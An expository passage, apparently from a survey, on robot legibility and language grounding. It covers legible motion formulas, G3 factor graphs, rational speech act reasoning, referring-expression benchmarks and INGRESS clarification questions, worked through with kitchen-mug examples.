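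A predictable movement can be slow to reveal its goal. If a hand reaches straight for one of two neighbouring mugs, its path is predictable, but for much of the way the hand could be going to either. A hand that swings wide of the other mug takes a less expected path but reveals its goal sooner.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, estimate the probability that an observer assigns to a goal G after seeing the hand move from its start S to its current position Q:

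$$P(G \mid \text{path so far}) = \frac{1}{Z} \cdot \frac{\exp(-C - V_G(Q))}{\exp(-V_G(S))} \cdot P(G)$$

Here C is the cost of the path so far, and V<sub>G</sub>(Q) and V<sub>G</sub>(S) are the costs of the lowest-cost routes to G from the current position and from the start. P(G) is the probability the observer gave the goal before the hand moved, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula assumes that people expect efficient movement, so the bigger the detour the hand would be making to reach a goal, the less likely that goal becomes.

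The cost can be the length of the path, as in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026). Suppose mugs A and B now stand on the counter, 20 centimetres apart, with A on the left. The hand starts 50 centimetres back from the midpoint between them. Each 10 centimetres of path adds one unit of cost, and the observer at first thinks both mugs are equally likely to be the target. The table compares two reaches for mug A when the hand is 25 centimetres forward. One goes straight to the mug, and the other has swung out 15 centimetres left of centre.

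| | Straight reach | Wide reach |
|---|---|---|
| Detour if the hand is going to A | 0 cm | 3.7 cm |
| Detour if the hand is going to B | 3.7 cm | 13.5 cm |
| Probability of A | 59% | 73% |

For the straight reach, the detours differ by 0.37 units, so the probability of A is 1 / (1 + e<sup>−0.37</sup>), or 59 per cent. For the wide reach, they differ by 0.99 units, so the probability is 73 per cent. The robot travels less than four centimetres further to make its goal clearer. To score a whole movement, Dragan and Srinivasa average this probability over time, giving more weight to the early part, when the information is most useful.

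They tested the idea with videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot and a person, each reaching for one of two objects. Some of the 432 people recruited online had to stop the video as soon as they knew the goal. On a score that rewarded early correct answers, legible movements averaged 6.75 and predictable ones 5.73, a statistically significant but small difference. Random guessing would have scored 2.5. One difficulty is that people disagree about what is efficient for a robot. When the researchers asked five more people how they expected the two-armed robot to reach, each described a different path.

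In a second experiment with 297 usable responses, moderately exaggerated paths were clearly more legible than the direct one, but exaggerating them further brought no more benefit. Another 90 people saw only the first half of a path. Those who saw the most exaggerated version were less confident about the goal than those who saw a moderate one, and more likely to think the robot was heading for neither object.

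A robot cannot always make its goal clearer by exaggerating its motion. With three mugs in a row, the direct path to the middle one is the clearest, since a swing to either side suggests a different mug. The method can also bring the arm closer to an obstacle than people expect, which is a problem if the obstacle is the sugar bowl the user wants left alone.

In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015) tested a real robot with 18 people. The robot fetched coloured cups for tea orders, and each person had to work out which cup it was reaching for and collect the matching ingredients. People coordinated better with predictable movement than with movement planned only to reach the cup and avoid collisions, and better still with legible movement. The comparison made the collision-avoiding planner look worse than it was, because the researchers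 picked its least legible paths. Some participants thought the robot was trying to deceive them.

None of these observers had given the robot an instruction. A user who has just asked for mug A expects the hand to go there, and the formula can include that expectation in P(G). Suppose she trusts the robot to choose correctly nine times out of ten, and it mistakenly reaches straight for mug B. Halfway through the movement in the last example, she would still put the probability of A at 86 per cent. If the robot took a wide path to B instead, she would still put it at 77 per cent. Legible motion would help her notice the error sooner, but her trust in the robot would make it harder to notice, as expectation does for controllers listening to read-backs.

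*Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) studies a situation closer to hers, in which a person steers a robot and the robot helps by guessing the goal. The method scores each small action by how much more likely it would be under the robot's inferred goal than under the most easily confused alternative. The robot can therefore show its guess while the person can still steer it elsewhere.

### What each display can reveal

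Suppose the user gives a longer instruction: "Put the red mug next to the kettle, then fill the kettle, and don't move the sugar bowl." She now needs to check that the agent has understood an object, a relation, an order of steps and a prohibition.

| Display | Object | Relation | Order of steps | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-back in new words | Yes, if it mentions something only one mug has | Roughly, unless it gives a side or distance | Yes | Yes |
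| Pointing | Yes, if the mugs are far enough apart | Only by pointing at the destination too | Hard to follow | No |
| Outline on an image | Yes | With a second mark for the destination | With numbered marks | With a mark that the user understands |
| Projected or overlaid plan | Yes | Yes, including side and distance | Yes, if animated | Shows that this plan avoids the bowl |
| Legible motion | Yes, during the reach | Only once the mug is on its way | One step at a time | No |

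Prohibitions are the hardest to show because they concern what the robot will not do. An animation of the arm passing the sugar bowl looks the same whether the robot has understood that it must leave the bowl alone or just has no reason to touch it yet. If a saucepan later blocks the path, only the robot that has understood the rule will look for another route that leaves the bowl alone. Words can state the rule directly. In *A Multimodal GUI Architecture for Interfacing with LLM-Based Conversational Assistants*, van Dam (2025) gives the example of a restaurant worker who reads back a telephone order as a large vegetarian pizza with extra cheese "and no onions".

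A robot can combine displays, using an outline for the mug and a sentence for the sugar bowl. Pilots' experience suggests that it should still keep the sentence short.

### Previews of a plan

Current agents that operate a computer through its screen can show their plan before they start. As van Dam describes them, these agents take a screenshot, and a language model drafts a series of clicks and typing. After each step, the agent takes a new screenshot and may revise the remaining steps. The user's approval of the first plan may not cover these revisions, so the agent needs to show her any that affect the result.

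A list of clicks is also a poor read-back for someone who does not know the program. Van Dam notes that a "Cancel" button during a purchase might close a small window or abandon the whole order. The preview "Click Cancel" is accurate in both cases, so the user can't tell from it which result the agent expects. If the preview is "Close this window and keep your order", she can object if she wanted something else. She can also watch the pointer move and the text appear, if the agent works slowly enough for her to follow.

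For a request such as "delete the old holiday photos", a preview could display "214 photos from the folder Spain, all taken before 2015" with small copies of the pictures. This shows the user how the agent has interpreted both "old" and "holiday". She might still approve the deletion without looking closely, but if she does look, she can spot any album she wanted to keep.

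## From 2000 to 2014: probability models that match phrases to objects, places and relations

Winograd defined every word in SHRDLU's vocabulary by hand. This was feasible for about 200 words and a table of blocks, but people who have never seen a program's word list may call the same load a pallet, a skid or a set of six tyres. From 2000 on, researchers increasingly built programs that learned from examples how people's words relate to things in the environment.

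Route directions were an early test. In 2006 Matt MacMahon and colleagues built a program that followed written directions through simulated buildings, using symbols its designers had defined. David Chen and Raymond Mooney, and separately Cynthia Matuszek and colleagues, then used learned semantic parsing, which translates a sentence into a formal expression a program can execute. For *Learning to Parse Natural Language Commands*, Matuszek's group trained a parser on English commands paired with robot commands. The parser could then translate new directions for an unfamiliar map, including ones that required a loop, such as "keep going until you reach a door".

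Kollar, Tellex and colleagues (2017), in *Generalized Grounding Graphs*, point out that the designers of these parsers still had to supply relations such as TO and NEAR. A parser could learn that "by" and "close to" both mean NEAR, but a programmer had to write the test for whether a mug is near a kettle.

### How a sentence becomes a graph

The Generalized Grounding Graphs (G3) method learns those tests as well. *Understanding Natural Language Commands for Robotic Navigation and Mobile Manipulation* (Tellex, Kollar and colleagues, 2011) describes it, using a robotic forklift as the main example. The robot starts with a map that gives the location, shape and name of each object. A parser splits the instruction into phrases, and each phrase gets a factor, a function that scores how well its words fit a particular choice of things. For example, "Put the red mug next to the kettle" produces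 four factors.

| Words | What the robot must choose | What the factor scores |
|---|---|---|
| "the red mug" | An object | How well the words fit that object |
| "the kettle" | An object | How well the words fit that object |
| "next to" | A place | How well the words fit that place, given the kettle |
| "put" | A series of movements | How well the word fits the movements, given the mug and the place |

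A factor graph is a diagram that joins each factor to the choices it depends on. In G3, the instruction's grammar determines which choices each factor joins. In "put the red mug next to the kettle", the last four words give a destination, so the factor for "next to" joins a place to the kettle. In "go to the red mug next to the kettle", the same four words describe the mug, so the factor joins the mug to the kettle. SHRDLU's search programs also followed the grammar, but each of their tests returned only true or false.

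G3 multiplies the scores together:

$$\text{score}(\gamma_1,\dots,\gamma_N)=\prod_m p(\phi_m=\text{true}\mid\lambda_m,\gamma_{m_1},\dots,\gamma_{m_k})$$

Here λ<sub>m</sub> stands for the words of phrase m, and each γ is an object, place or movement that the robot might choose. The variable φ<sub>m</sub> is true if the words fit the choices connected to that factor. The robot looks for the set of choices with the highest product. Because each phrase has its own factor, a robot that has learned "on" from pallets and trucks can use it in a new sentence.

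### The red mug in numbers

Suppose the factor for "the red mug" gives mug A 0.9, mug B 0.6 and the blue mug 0.1. Mug B scores lower than mug A because the shelf is in shadow, which makes the mug's red look brownish. Each number is the probability that the words fit that object, so the three need not add up to one, and two identical mugs could both score 0.9. If the phrase refers to exactly one of the objects, and the robot has no other reason to favour any of them, dividing each score by the total of 1.6 gives the probability that the phrase refers to that object.

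| | Mug A | Mug B | Blue mug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for "the red mug" | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Score divided by 1.6 | 0.5625 | 0.375 | 0.0625 |

Mug A scores highest only because of the lighting. If a lamp above the shelf were on, mug B might also score 0.9, and each red mug would then have a probability of 47 per cent. The robot could not tell from either result which mug the user drank from this morning.

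A relation adds a second factor. Suppose mug B and the blue mug are now beside the kettle, and the user says, "Wash the red mug next to the kettle."

| | Mug A | Mug B | Blue mug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for "the red mug" | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Score for "next to" the kettle | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Product | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Product divided by 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.75 | 0.11 |

Mug B now has the highest product, even though its colour is still a poor match. The factor for "the kettle" multiplies all three products by the same amount, so it doesn't affect their ranking.

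In the original instruction, "put the red mug next to the kettle", the same words do not help the robot choose a mug, because the relation scores places on the counter rather than mugs. Mug A stays at 0.5625 however carefully the user describes the destination, unless the factor for "put" favours one of the mugs.

### Training and the forklift test

Each factor gets its score from a weighted sum of features:

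$$p(\phi_m\mid\text{words and choices})=\frac{1}{Z}\exp\big(\theta_1 s_1+\theta_2 s_2+\cdots\big)$$

Each s is a feature with a value of 1 or 0, and each θ is the weight of the feature beside it. Z makes the probabilities of "fits" and "does not fit" add up to one. For example, one feature is 1 only if the second object supports the first and the phrase contains the word "on". Tellex and colleagues wrote the geometric measurements by hand and combined them with every word in the training data, which gave 147,274 features. Training found the weights that best explained a set of labelled examples.

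To collect the examples, the researchers showed 22 videos of a simulated forklift to 45 people online, who typed 285 commands that would make an expert driver do the same thing. They then linked the phrases for objects and places to the right things by hand. They made wrong examples by pairing phrases with things at random, but this often matched "the pallet" with a different pallet that the phrase fitted equally well, so they relabelled those pairs as correct. Relabelling them was sensible for teaching the meaning of "pallet", but the model learned only which objects a phrase fits, because it had no examples of how to tell which of two suitable pallets a speaker had in mind.

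On videos it had not seen, the model correctly judged whether a phrase matched an object 91 per cent of the time and whether a phrase matched a place 70 per cent of the time. It handled "on the trailer" well but often failed on place phrases that depend on a viewpoint or a comparison, such as "just to the right of the furthest skid of tires".

Tellex and colleagues then had the simulated forklift carry out commands and asked people online whether each video showed the forklift executing the command.

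| What the judges saw | Judged correct |
|---|---|
| A command with the video that its writer had described | 91% |
| A command with an unrelated video | 11% |
| The forklift choosing among feasible actions at random | 28% |
| G3 on all test commands, with hand-corrected parses | 47% |
| G3 on its 30 most confident commands, with hand-corrected parses | 63% |
| G3 on its 30 most confident commands, with automatic parses | 54% |

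The model scored higher on the commands it was confident about, which suggests that its probabilities carried some information about when it was right. Later robots used such information to decide whether to ask a question. The 47 per cent probably overstates how well the system would work in practice, because a robot in use would have to rely on automatic parses. The judges also had not written the commands, so a judge who read "pick up the tire pallet" could reasonably accept either of two tyre pallets, even if the writer had meant a particular one.

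The 2011 model could not handle pronouns, conditions or prohibitions such as "don't pick up the pallet". Kollar and colleagues also adapted the method to route directions. In one test, a robot exploring a building was told to go towards a hall "but don't go down the hallway" and to turn right into a kitchen. It went down the hallway, found no kitchen and turned back. A robot can undo that mistake by retracing its path, but if it ignores "don't move the sugar bowl", it may spill the sugar before it can correct itself.

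### Why the speaker chose these words

G3 tests a description against each object. A listener can also consider what else the speaker could have said. The user thinks of mug B as the guests' mug, so she would probably have called it that if she had wanted it. "The red mug" is therefore more likely to mean mug A.

The rational speech act model turns this reasoning into three steps. Goodman and Frank, in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, define a literal listener, a speaker who chooses words with that listener in mind, and a pragmatic listener who reasons about the speaker. For an object r and a phrase u:

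$$P_{\text{literal}}(r\mid u)\propto [u\text{ fits }r]\;P(r)$$

$$P_{\text{speaker}}(u\mid r)\propto \exp\big(\alpha\log P_{\text{literal}}(r\mid u)\big)$$

$$P_{\text{pragmatic}}(r\mid u)\propto P_{\text{speaker}}(u\mid r)\;P(r)$$

The bracketed term is 1 if the phrase fits the object and 0 otherwise. P(r) is the probability, before anyone speaks, that the speaker will refer to the object, and α sets how strongly the speaker prefers phrases that leave the listener less uncertain.

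Suppose the two red mugs are the only candidates, they are equally likely at first, and α is 1. "The red mug" fits both mugs, and "the guests' mug" fits only B.

| | Mug A | Mug B |
|---|---|---|
| Literal listener's probability after "the red mug" | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that a speaker who wants this mug says "the red mug" | 100% | 33% |
| Pragmatic listener's probability after "the red mug" | 75% | 25% |

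The 33 per cent arises because the literal listener assigns B a probability of 100 per cent after "the guests' mug" but only 50 per cent after "the red mug", so the speaker is twice as likely to choose the first phrase.

This inference works only if both the robot and the speaker know the name "the guests' mug". A visitor who has never heard the name might say "the red mug" for either mug. The robot's prior expectations can also outweigh the inference. Suppose guests have just arrived, making mug B four times as likely to be wanted as mug A. In the model's original version, where the speaker considers only how many objects each phrase fits, the probability of mug A falls to 43 per cent.

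Evidence that people reason this way is mixed. Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, asked people online to bet on which of three shapes a speaker meant by a word such as "blue". The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with the average bets. But Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021), in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, calculate that this reasoning could single out an answer in only about 17 per cent of the trials. In many of the others, the word applied to just one shape, or no reasoning could have identified the intended shape. In their own three experiments, the model fitted listeners' choices no better than a literal-listener model that also took account of which objects stood out.

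Sikos and colleagues also discuss a replication that used only the informative cases. In it, 64 per cent of listeners chose the object the pragmatic account predicts when the word was "green", but only 35 per cent did when it was "circle". People had one attempt at an artificial game, so they may reason more carefully in a real kitchen. Even so, these results are weak evidence that an agent could safely move a mug without checking.

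### Requests that a person can resolve

A robot can also use a model of its listener to choose its own words. *Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics* (Tellex, Knepper and colleagues, 2014) applied this to robots that assemble flat-pack tables and sometimes need a person to hand them a part. The robot starts with the action it needs and searches for a sentence that will lead a person to do it. This is called "inverse semantics" because ordinary, or forward, semantics goes from words to things.

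The simplest search picks the sentence that best fits the desired action. This favours short, vague requests, because every added phrase multiplies the score by another number no greater than one. The researchers' better method estimates how likely the listener is to choose the right action:

$$h(\Lambda)=\frac{\sum_{\Gamma:\,\gamma_a=\gamma_a^*}p(\Phi\mid\Gamma,\Lambda,M)}{\sum_{\Gamma'}p(\Phi\mid\Gamma',\Lambda,M)}$$

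Λ is the sentence, M is the robot's map, and Γ is one complete way of matching the phrases to things. The numerator adds up G3's scores for the interpretations in which the person does what the robot wants (γ<sub>a</sub>*), and the denominator adds up the scores for all interpretations. This is the same kind of division that gave 0.5625 for mug A.

Suppose the kitchen robot needs to refer to mug A, and "by the sink" scores 0.9 for that mug and 0.05 for each of the other mugs.

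| Phrase | Fit to mug A | Chance that the listener picks mug A |
|---|---|---|
| "the red mug" | 0.90 | 56% |
| "the red mug by the sink" | 0.81 | 96% |

The simple search would choose the first phrase, and the better method would choose the second. A robot could choose the wording of a read-back in the same way.

In an online test, people read a robot's request and picked the matching action from five videos. They were right 21 per cent of the time after "Help me", which is about chance, and 47 per cent after a template such as "Please hand me part 2". Accuracy was 52.3 per cent with requests from the simple search, 64.3 per cent with those from the better method, and 94 per cent with those written by people. Many errors came from the robot's small vocabulary. For example, people confused the leg "near" the black table with the one "under" it, and the robot's vocabulary did not include "next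 to".

*Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics* also reports a study in which 16 people worked on their own assembly task and helped the robots when asked. Half heard only "Please help me", and the other half heard requests chosen by the better method. The share of interventions without an error rose from 57.1 to 77.6 per cent. The share that succeeded within a minute rose from 70.3 to 80 per cent, but that difference could easily be chance. People who heard "Please help me" could try several things within the minute, which probably narrowed the gap. The study shows that a specific request works better than an uninformative one, but it did not compare the method with a sensible request written by a person.

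Later robots used the method to ask clarification questions. *An Intelligence Architecture for Grounded Language Communication with Field Robots* (Howard, Stump and colleagues, 2022) describes ground vehicles that do this when an instruction fits several objects. The software searches for a description unique to each candidate, then asks the operator which one they mean.

### When the robot and the user see different things

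Every probability in these models depends on the robot's map. Suppose the camera misses mug A behind a saucepan. Only mug B and the blue mug remain, with scores of 0.6 and 0.1, so mug B's probability rises from 37.5 to 86 per cent. The robot is now more confident, but any mug it chooses will be wrong because the right one is missing from its map. The table-assembly experiments largely avoided this problem because motion-capture cameras tracked every part.

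Chai, Fang and colleagues (2016), in *Collaborative Language Grounding Toward Situated Human-Robot Dialogue*, studied the effects of poorer perception. In one experiment, two people discussed the same scene, but one saw the original picture and the other saw a crude version produced by simple vision software. When the first person described a blue cup, the second replied, "not a cup, I see there is a square, it is blue". They agreed on that description and used the object to find the yellow pepper underneath.

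Relations can help a robot in the same way. When vision software failed to recognise 85 per cent of the objects, a program that compared the relations in people's descriptions with those in the image still found the right referent for 66 per cent of those objects.

Describing objects to a person is also difficult. One of the group's programs generated descriptions with 84.2 per cent accuracy when its perception was perfect and 45 per cent when it was not. In a later experiment, accuracy rose from 47.2 to 68.9 per cent when the robot gave the description in short pieces and waited for a response after each. It might say "under the pepper", wait for a "yes", and then mention a group of three objects. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs had seen people describe tangram figures in much the same way.

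The most important result for users came from an experiment in which people taught a robot the names of objects. One version only accepted or rejected what it heard, with replies such as "Got it". The other also described what it saw, as in "the orange bottle is Eric". People were more likely to believe that the first version had learned all the names, but this belief did not reflect what it had learned. When the robot misrecognised most of the objects, the version that described what it saw learned significantly more names correctly, because its descriptions let people notice when the robot's "bottle" was not the object they meant.

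### What a user could see, and what replaced the parser

G3 gives a separate match and confidence score for each phrase. A robot could outline its choice for each phrase on a camera image and mark the doubtful ones. The user would learn more from this than from the figure 0.5625. The forklift researchers did not test such a display, and their judges saw only the finished movement. Kollar and colleagues argue that neural networks that do not split a command into phrases make it harder to tell which parts the system has understood.

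The models' vocabularies were a more serious limit. "Parallel" appeared only twice in the forklift commands, and the model did not learn it. G3 could use photo captions to guess at some unfamiliar nouns, so it could infer that the room with a crib and a changing table was "the baby's bedroom". But the designers still chose the geometric measurements and possible actions. As late as 2022, Howard and colleagues had to add symbols by hand so that their vehicles could handle "before" and "after". In their experiments, the mission-planning software translated only four actions: navigate, follow, report and push.

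Language models have since taken over the parsing step in many systems. Given "put the red mug next to the kettle, then fill it, and don't move the sugar bowl", a current model can list the objects, the destination, the order of the steps and the prohibition. It can usually work out that "it" means the kettle, without anyone first writing a grammar or labelling commands for that kitchen. Another component must still compare each phrase with the camera image, as G3's factors did, and the parser must keep the details needed for this comparison. If the user says "the red mug by the sink" and the language model shortens it to "red mug", the robot again has two mugs to choose between.

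## From 2014: neural networks that find the described object, and robots that ask which one is meant

The forklift model of 2011 needed a map that already listed every object, along with geometric measurements that its designers wrote by hand. From 2014 on, researchers trained neural networks to match phrases to objects directly in photographs. In this task, called referring expression comprehension, the network receives a photograph and a phrase such as "the red mug by the sink" and returns either a box around the mug or a mask that marks its exact pixels. Training takes many thousands of phrases paired with the objects they describe.

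### Phrases from a two-player game

*ReferItGame* (Kazemzadeh, Ordonez and colleagues, 2014) describes an online game that collects such phrases. Player 1 sees a photograph with one object outlined in red and types a phrase for it. Player 2 sees the same photograph without the outline, reads the phrase and clicks on the object. If the click is right, both players score points and swap roles. A timer encourages players to write quickly, which makes the phrases more natural. The game produced 130,525 phrases for 96,654 objects in nearly 20,000 photographs. About half of the phrases only named the object, without giving its colour, size or position.

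A correct click can mean that the phrase was enough to find the object, but it can also be luck. Suppose the outline is around mug A, one of two red mugs, and Player 1 types "the red mug". Player 2 has to guess and is right half the time. When the guess is right, the dataset records mug A as the referent of a phrase that fits both mugs. Player 2 cannot ask which one Player 1 means, so the data contain no examples in which the right response is a question.

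Later datasets used photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. *SaFiRe* (2025) compares three of them. Phrases in RefCOCO and RefCOCO+ average 3.6 words, and RefCOCO+ leaves out position words such as "left". Phrases in RefCOCOg average 8.4 words and give more detail about location and appearance.

### How a box counts as correct

Researchers compare the network's box with the correct one by dividing the area the boxes share by the total area they cover:

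$$\text{IoU}=\frac{\text{area in both boxes}}{\text{area in either box}}$$

IoU stands for "intersection over union". The usual pass mark is 0.5. Suppose mug A fills a square of 100 by 100 pixels, and the network draws a box of the same size 30 pixels too far to the left. The boxes share 7,000 pixels and together cover 13,000, so the score is 0.54 and the answer counts as correct. With a pass mark of 0.9, the box could be at most 5 pixels off.

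A model can reach the lower pass mark without choosing between two objects. If one red mug stands slightly in front of the other, and each mug's own box covers 10,000 pixels, a single box around both might be 190 pixels wide and 100 high. It would score 10,000 / 19,000, or 0.53, whichever mug was the right answer.

### From proposed regions to written coordinates

The first networks scored the phrase against a list of regions that separate software had proposed as possible objects. If the software missed an object, the network could not choose it. The network in *INGRESS* (Shridhar, Mittal and Hsu, 2019) found the right object for 77 per cent of one set of RefCOCO phrases when people had drawn the candidate boxes, and for 58 per cent when software had proposed them.

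Sato, Sanda and colleagues (2026), in *FORUM*, describe how later networks such as MDETR and Grounding DINO processed the image and the phrase together and produced boxes themselves, and how general vision-language models then made a specialised detector unnecessary for many everyday pictures. These models take images and text and produce text or image locations, so a user can ask one where the red mug is and get the coordinates of a box.

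One of these models, CogVLM, scored 92.44 per cent on RefCOCO, which left little room for improvement. *Revisiting Referring Expression Comprehension Evaluation in the Era of Large Multimodal Models* reports labelling errors in 14 per cent of RefCOCO, 24 per cent of RefCOCO+ and 5 per cent of RefCOCOg. CogVLM's score therefore suggests either that the model reproduced some of the errors or that many of them were too small to affect the score.

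### How much of the phrase a model needs

A high score does not show that a model used the whole phrase. Cirik, Morency and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2018), in *Visual Referring Expression Recognition*, tested this on RefCOCOg by retraining a network on altered phrases. The network chose among boxes that people had drawn.

| What the network received | Right object |
|---|---|
| The whole phrase | 70.5% |
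| The words in random order | 67.5% |
| Only the nouns and adjectives | 68.7% |
| Only the image | 41.1% |
| (Random choice) | 20.4% |

The network that received no phrase did twice as well as chance because the dataset's makers used an object only if the photograph contained at least one more of the same type. In a picture with one kettle and two mugs, the answer is therefore a mug, and the network only has to guess which one. The words "next to" and "behind" contributed very little, although the network's designers had built it specifically to handle relations.

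Cirik and colleagues trained a new network for each kind of alteration. Their results show that a network can do well on this dataset without word order, but a network trained on normal phrases might still use word order. People can often manage without it too. Someone who reads "sink the red by mug the" still knows which mug to look for. In *Words aren't enough, their order matters*, Akula, Gella and colleagues (2020) showed each scrambled RefCOCOg phrase to five people, and for 83.7 per cent of the phrases at least three of the five picked the right object.

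Akula's group tested word order with phrases in which it changes the answer. They asked people to rewrite phrases to describe a different object in the same picture while keeping most of the words, so "the blue bike behind the red car" became "the red car behind the blue bike". ViLBERT, the best model at the time, picked the right object for 85.9 per cent of the phrases that people could still solve with the words scrambled, but for only 70.9 per cent of the rewritten ones. People were right for 96 per cent of a sample of the rewritten phrases.

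Newer benchmarks build in this difficulty. In *Ref-Adv* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026), every photograph contains at least two other objects of the same kind as the referent, and at least one of them fits part of the phrase. A language model wrote most of the phrases, with instructions to use only as much detail as necessary. Three people then had to agree that each phrase picked out exactly one object, and they rejected more than four-fifths of the model's phrases. The researchers repeated the earlier control experiments on a modern vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

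| Phrase given to the model | RefCOCO | Ref-Adv |
|---|---|---|
| The original phrase | 92.7% | 58.3% |
| The words in random order | 82.8% | 41.5% |
| One descriptive detail removed | 88.0% | 51.9% |
| "The one" | 35.1% | 21.4% |

Word order matters more on the new benchmark, as intended, but the effect of removing details is harder to explain. If every detail were necessary, removing one would leave at least two objects that fit, and a model that had relied on all the details would lose about half of its correct answers. Qwen lost only about a ninth. Some phrases may still contain unnecessary details, or the model may often have ignored the detail even before it was removed. A user who adds "by the sink" therefore can't assume that the extra words affected the model's choice.

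### Scores in 2026, and objects that are not there

Dong and colleagues also released a public set of 1,142 Ref-Adv phrases. The best model they list, the largest version of Qwen3.5, finds the right object for 68 per cent of them, and for 56.6 per cent of those with seven or more similar objects in the picture. Human experts scored 90.3 and 80.6 per cent on a random subset, according to the project page for *Ref-Adv* (2026). On another benchmark, *RefBench-PRO* (2025), no model scored above 72 per cent on the perception questions.

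In September 2026, Sato and colleagues raised the Ref-Adv score slightly, to 69.8 per cent, by combining three open models from different developers. Each model draws a box, and the method keeps the region that the most models chose. Answers were right more often when more models agreed, so a robot could treat disagreement as a reason to ask the user. Agreement would be less informative in the kitchen, where all three models might choose mug B because it is larger in the picture.

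The referent may also be missing from the picture. If mug A is in the dishwasher, the robot should say that it can't find the mug. The older datasets always include a referent, so they don't test this. According to *RefBench-PRO*, most models draw a box even when the object is absent, because they learned only from examples in which it was present. The people tested for *GroundingME* (2026) were right about such cases 91 per cent of the time. *Teaching MLLMs to Say No* (2026), which presents a method for training models to refuse in such cases, still describes absent objects as an unresolved problem.

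### INGRESS: a question built from the robot's own description

All of these benchmarks require an immediate answer, but INGRESS, the robot system from Shridhar's group, can ask the user what she meant. It works in three steps.

First, the system looks for objects that individually fit the description. Software marks regions in the camera image, and a captioning network writes a description of each one, such as "a red can of soda". The system then scores each region against the user's phrase in two ways. The first score is how likely the network would be to describe the region in the user's words. This can go wrong when part of an object looks like something else, as when the visible part of a crisp tube resembles a red cup. The second score measures how closely the network's description matches the user's phrase, allowing for synonyms, so "the green glass" and "the green cup" score 0.83.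 This can go wrong when most of the words match but the important one does not, as with "a blue cup on the table" and "a red cup on the table". The system uses both scores to separate the likely candidates from the other regions.

Second, if several candidates remain, another network describes how each relates to the others or to the whole picture. For "the red can next to the teddy bear", it might produce "can next to bear" for one pair of regions and "banana on the right" for another. The system again keeps the descriptions closest to the user's words.

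Third, if more than one object is still possible, the robot turns one of its descriptions into a question, such as "Do you mean the cup on the left?" The user can say yes or no, or correct the robot with a phrase such as "no, the red one". The description comes from the same image region that would guide the arm, so a wrong choice will usually show up in the question.

The robot also has to choose a question that will help. The researchers gave it 10 points for picking up the right object, minus 10 for the wrong one and minus 1 for each question, and assumed that users answer correctly 99 per cent of the time. Suppose there are two identical red mugs, and the user is equally likely to want either. If the robot picks one immediately, it scores 0 on average. Asking "Do you mean the red mug?" loses a point without helping it tell the mugs apart. If it asks "Do you mean the mug on the left?"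 instead, it still loses a point but will then pick correctly 99 per cent of the time, for an expected total of 8.8. From 2022, researchers began to study whether to ask at all as a separate question.

### Experiments with INGRESS and people

Shridhar and colleagues first tested how well the robot understood descriptions without asking questions. An experimenter pointed silently at one of about eight household objects, and a participant described it to the robot. Sixteen people did this in 15 scenes each.

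| System | Right object at the first attempt |
|---|---|
| INGRESS | 76.7% |
| INGRESS without relations | 53.3% |
| An earlier network, UMD Refexp | 31.3% |

The earlier network had come within three percentage points of INGRESS on RefCOCO, so the RefCOCO scores did not predict the gap on a real robot. The researchers attribute the gap partly to the earlier network's smaller training set, which was mostly phrases about relations. That network also could not handle phrases such as "on my left", which a third of the scenes required.

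In a second study, 24 people worked with a robot that had received an ambiguous instruction, such as "pick up the cup" in a scene with four cups of different colours. One version of the robot pointed at each object in turn and asked, "Do you mean this object?" It needed 2.75 questions on average. Another version used the points described above to plan its questions, and did not gesture at objects. It needed 1.45 questions on average and ended up with the right object in 89 per cent of trials. People also rated whether the robot communicated what information it needed, giving the planning version 4.25 out of 5 and the pointing version 1.63.

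The comparison gave the planned questions an advantage, because people in that group could answer "no, the red cup", while those in the pointing group could only say yes or no. Some of the saving probably came from these fuller answers. The study still shows that a person with no technical knowledge can correct this kind of robot in ordinary words.

People also copied the robot's wording. After it asked about "this apple on the bottom right", one person answered "no, the apple on the top left". A few said they would not otherwise have used such phrases. The tangram pairs had borrowed each other's descriptions in the same way. A robot can therefore use its questions to teach people phrases that it handles well.

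INGRESS could not count, so it failed on "the second can from the right on the top row". It also failed on brand names and partly hidden objects. David Hsu's group later built INVIGORATE (2021) to handle piles of objects. It also works out which objects are lying on top of others, and it plans its questions and grasps together, so it can ask which object the user wants and then clear away whatever is covering it.

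### Left of the kettle, from whose side?

Both players in the ReferIt game saw the same photograph, so "left" meant the left of the picture. In a kitchen, the user and the robot may face each other across the counter, so that the user's left is the robot's right. "Next to" and "closest to" depend only on distance, so they mean the same thing from either side.

A program can calculate this from positions on a floor plan. Let V be the viewpoint, K the kettle and P the mug, with x increasing to the east and y to the north:

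$$s=(K_x-V_x)(P_y-K_y)-(K_y-V_y)(P_x-K_x)$$

The mug is to the left of the kettle if s is positive and to the right if s is negative. Suppose the mug is 0.2 metres west of the kettle. For a user standing one metre south of the kettle, s is 0.2, so the mug is on the left. For a robot one metre north of the kettle, s is −0.2, so the mug is on the right.

The calculation is easy once the robot knows which viewpoint to use. INGRESS looked for words such as "my" and "your", and the experimenters entered each person's position by hand. If the user says only "the left mug", the robot has to guess the viewpoint. It can avoid the same ambiguity in its own questions by asking about "the mug by the sink".

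Zhang's (2025) master's thesis, *Object-Centric Grounding for Deployable and Interactive Vision-Language Navigation Agents*, describes SORT3D, a system that handles such relations in three-dimensional scenes. A language model determines what the instruction requires and calls small programs that test relations, some of which depend on viewpoint. The system can get the geometry right and still misjudge what a person meant. Given one description, it chose the rightmost pillow in the scene, although the sentence implied a pillow on the bed.

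Zhang also presents a dataset of 4.7 million statements about more than 11,500 scanned rooms, plus others that are deliberately wrong or ambiguous. If a person asks for "the remote on the table" when the remote is on the sofa, the system has to detect that no such object exists and suggest an alternative. That suggestion works as a clarification question, because the user learns what the robot found and can say whether it will do.

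### Agents that compare candidates before acting

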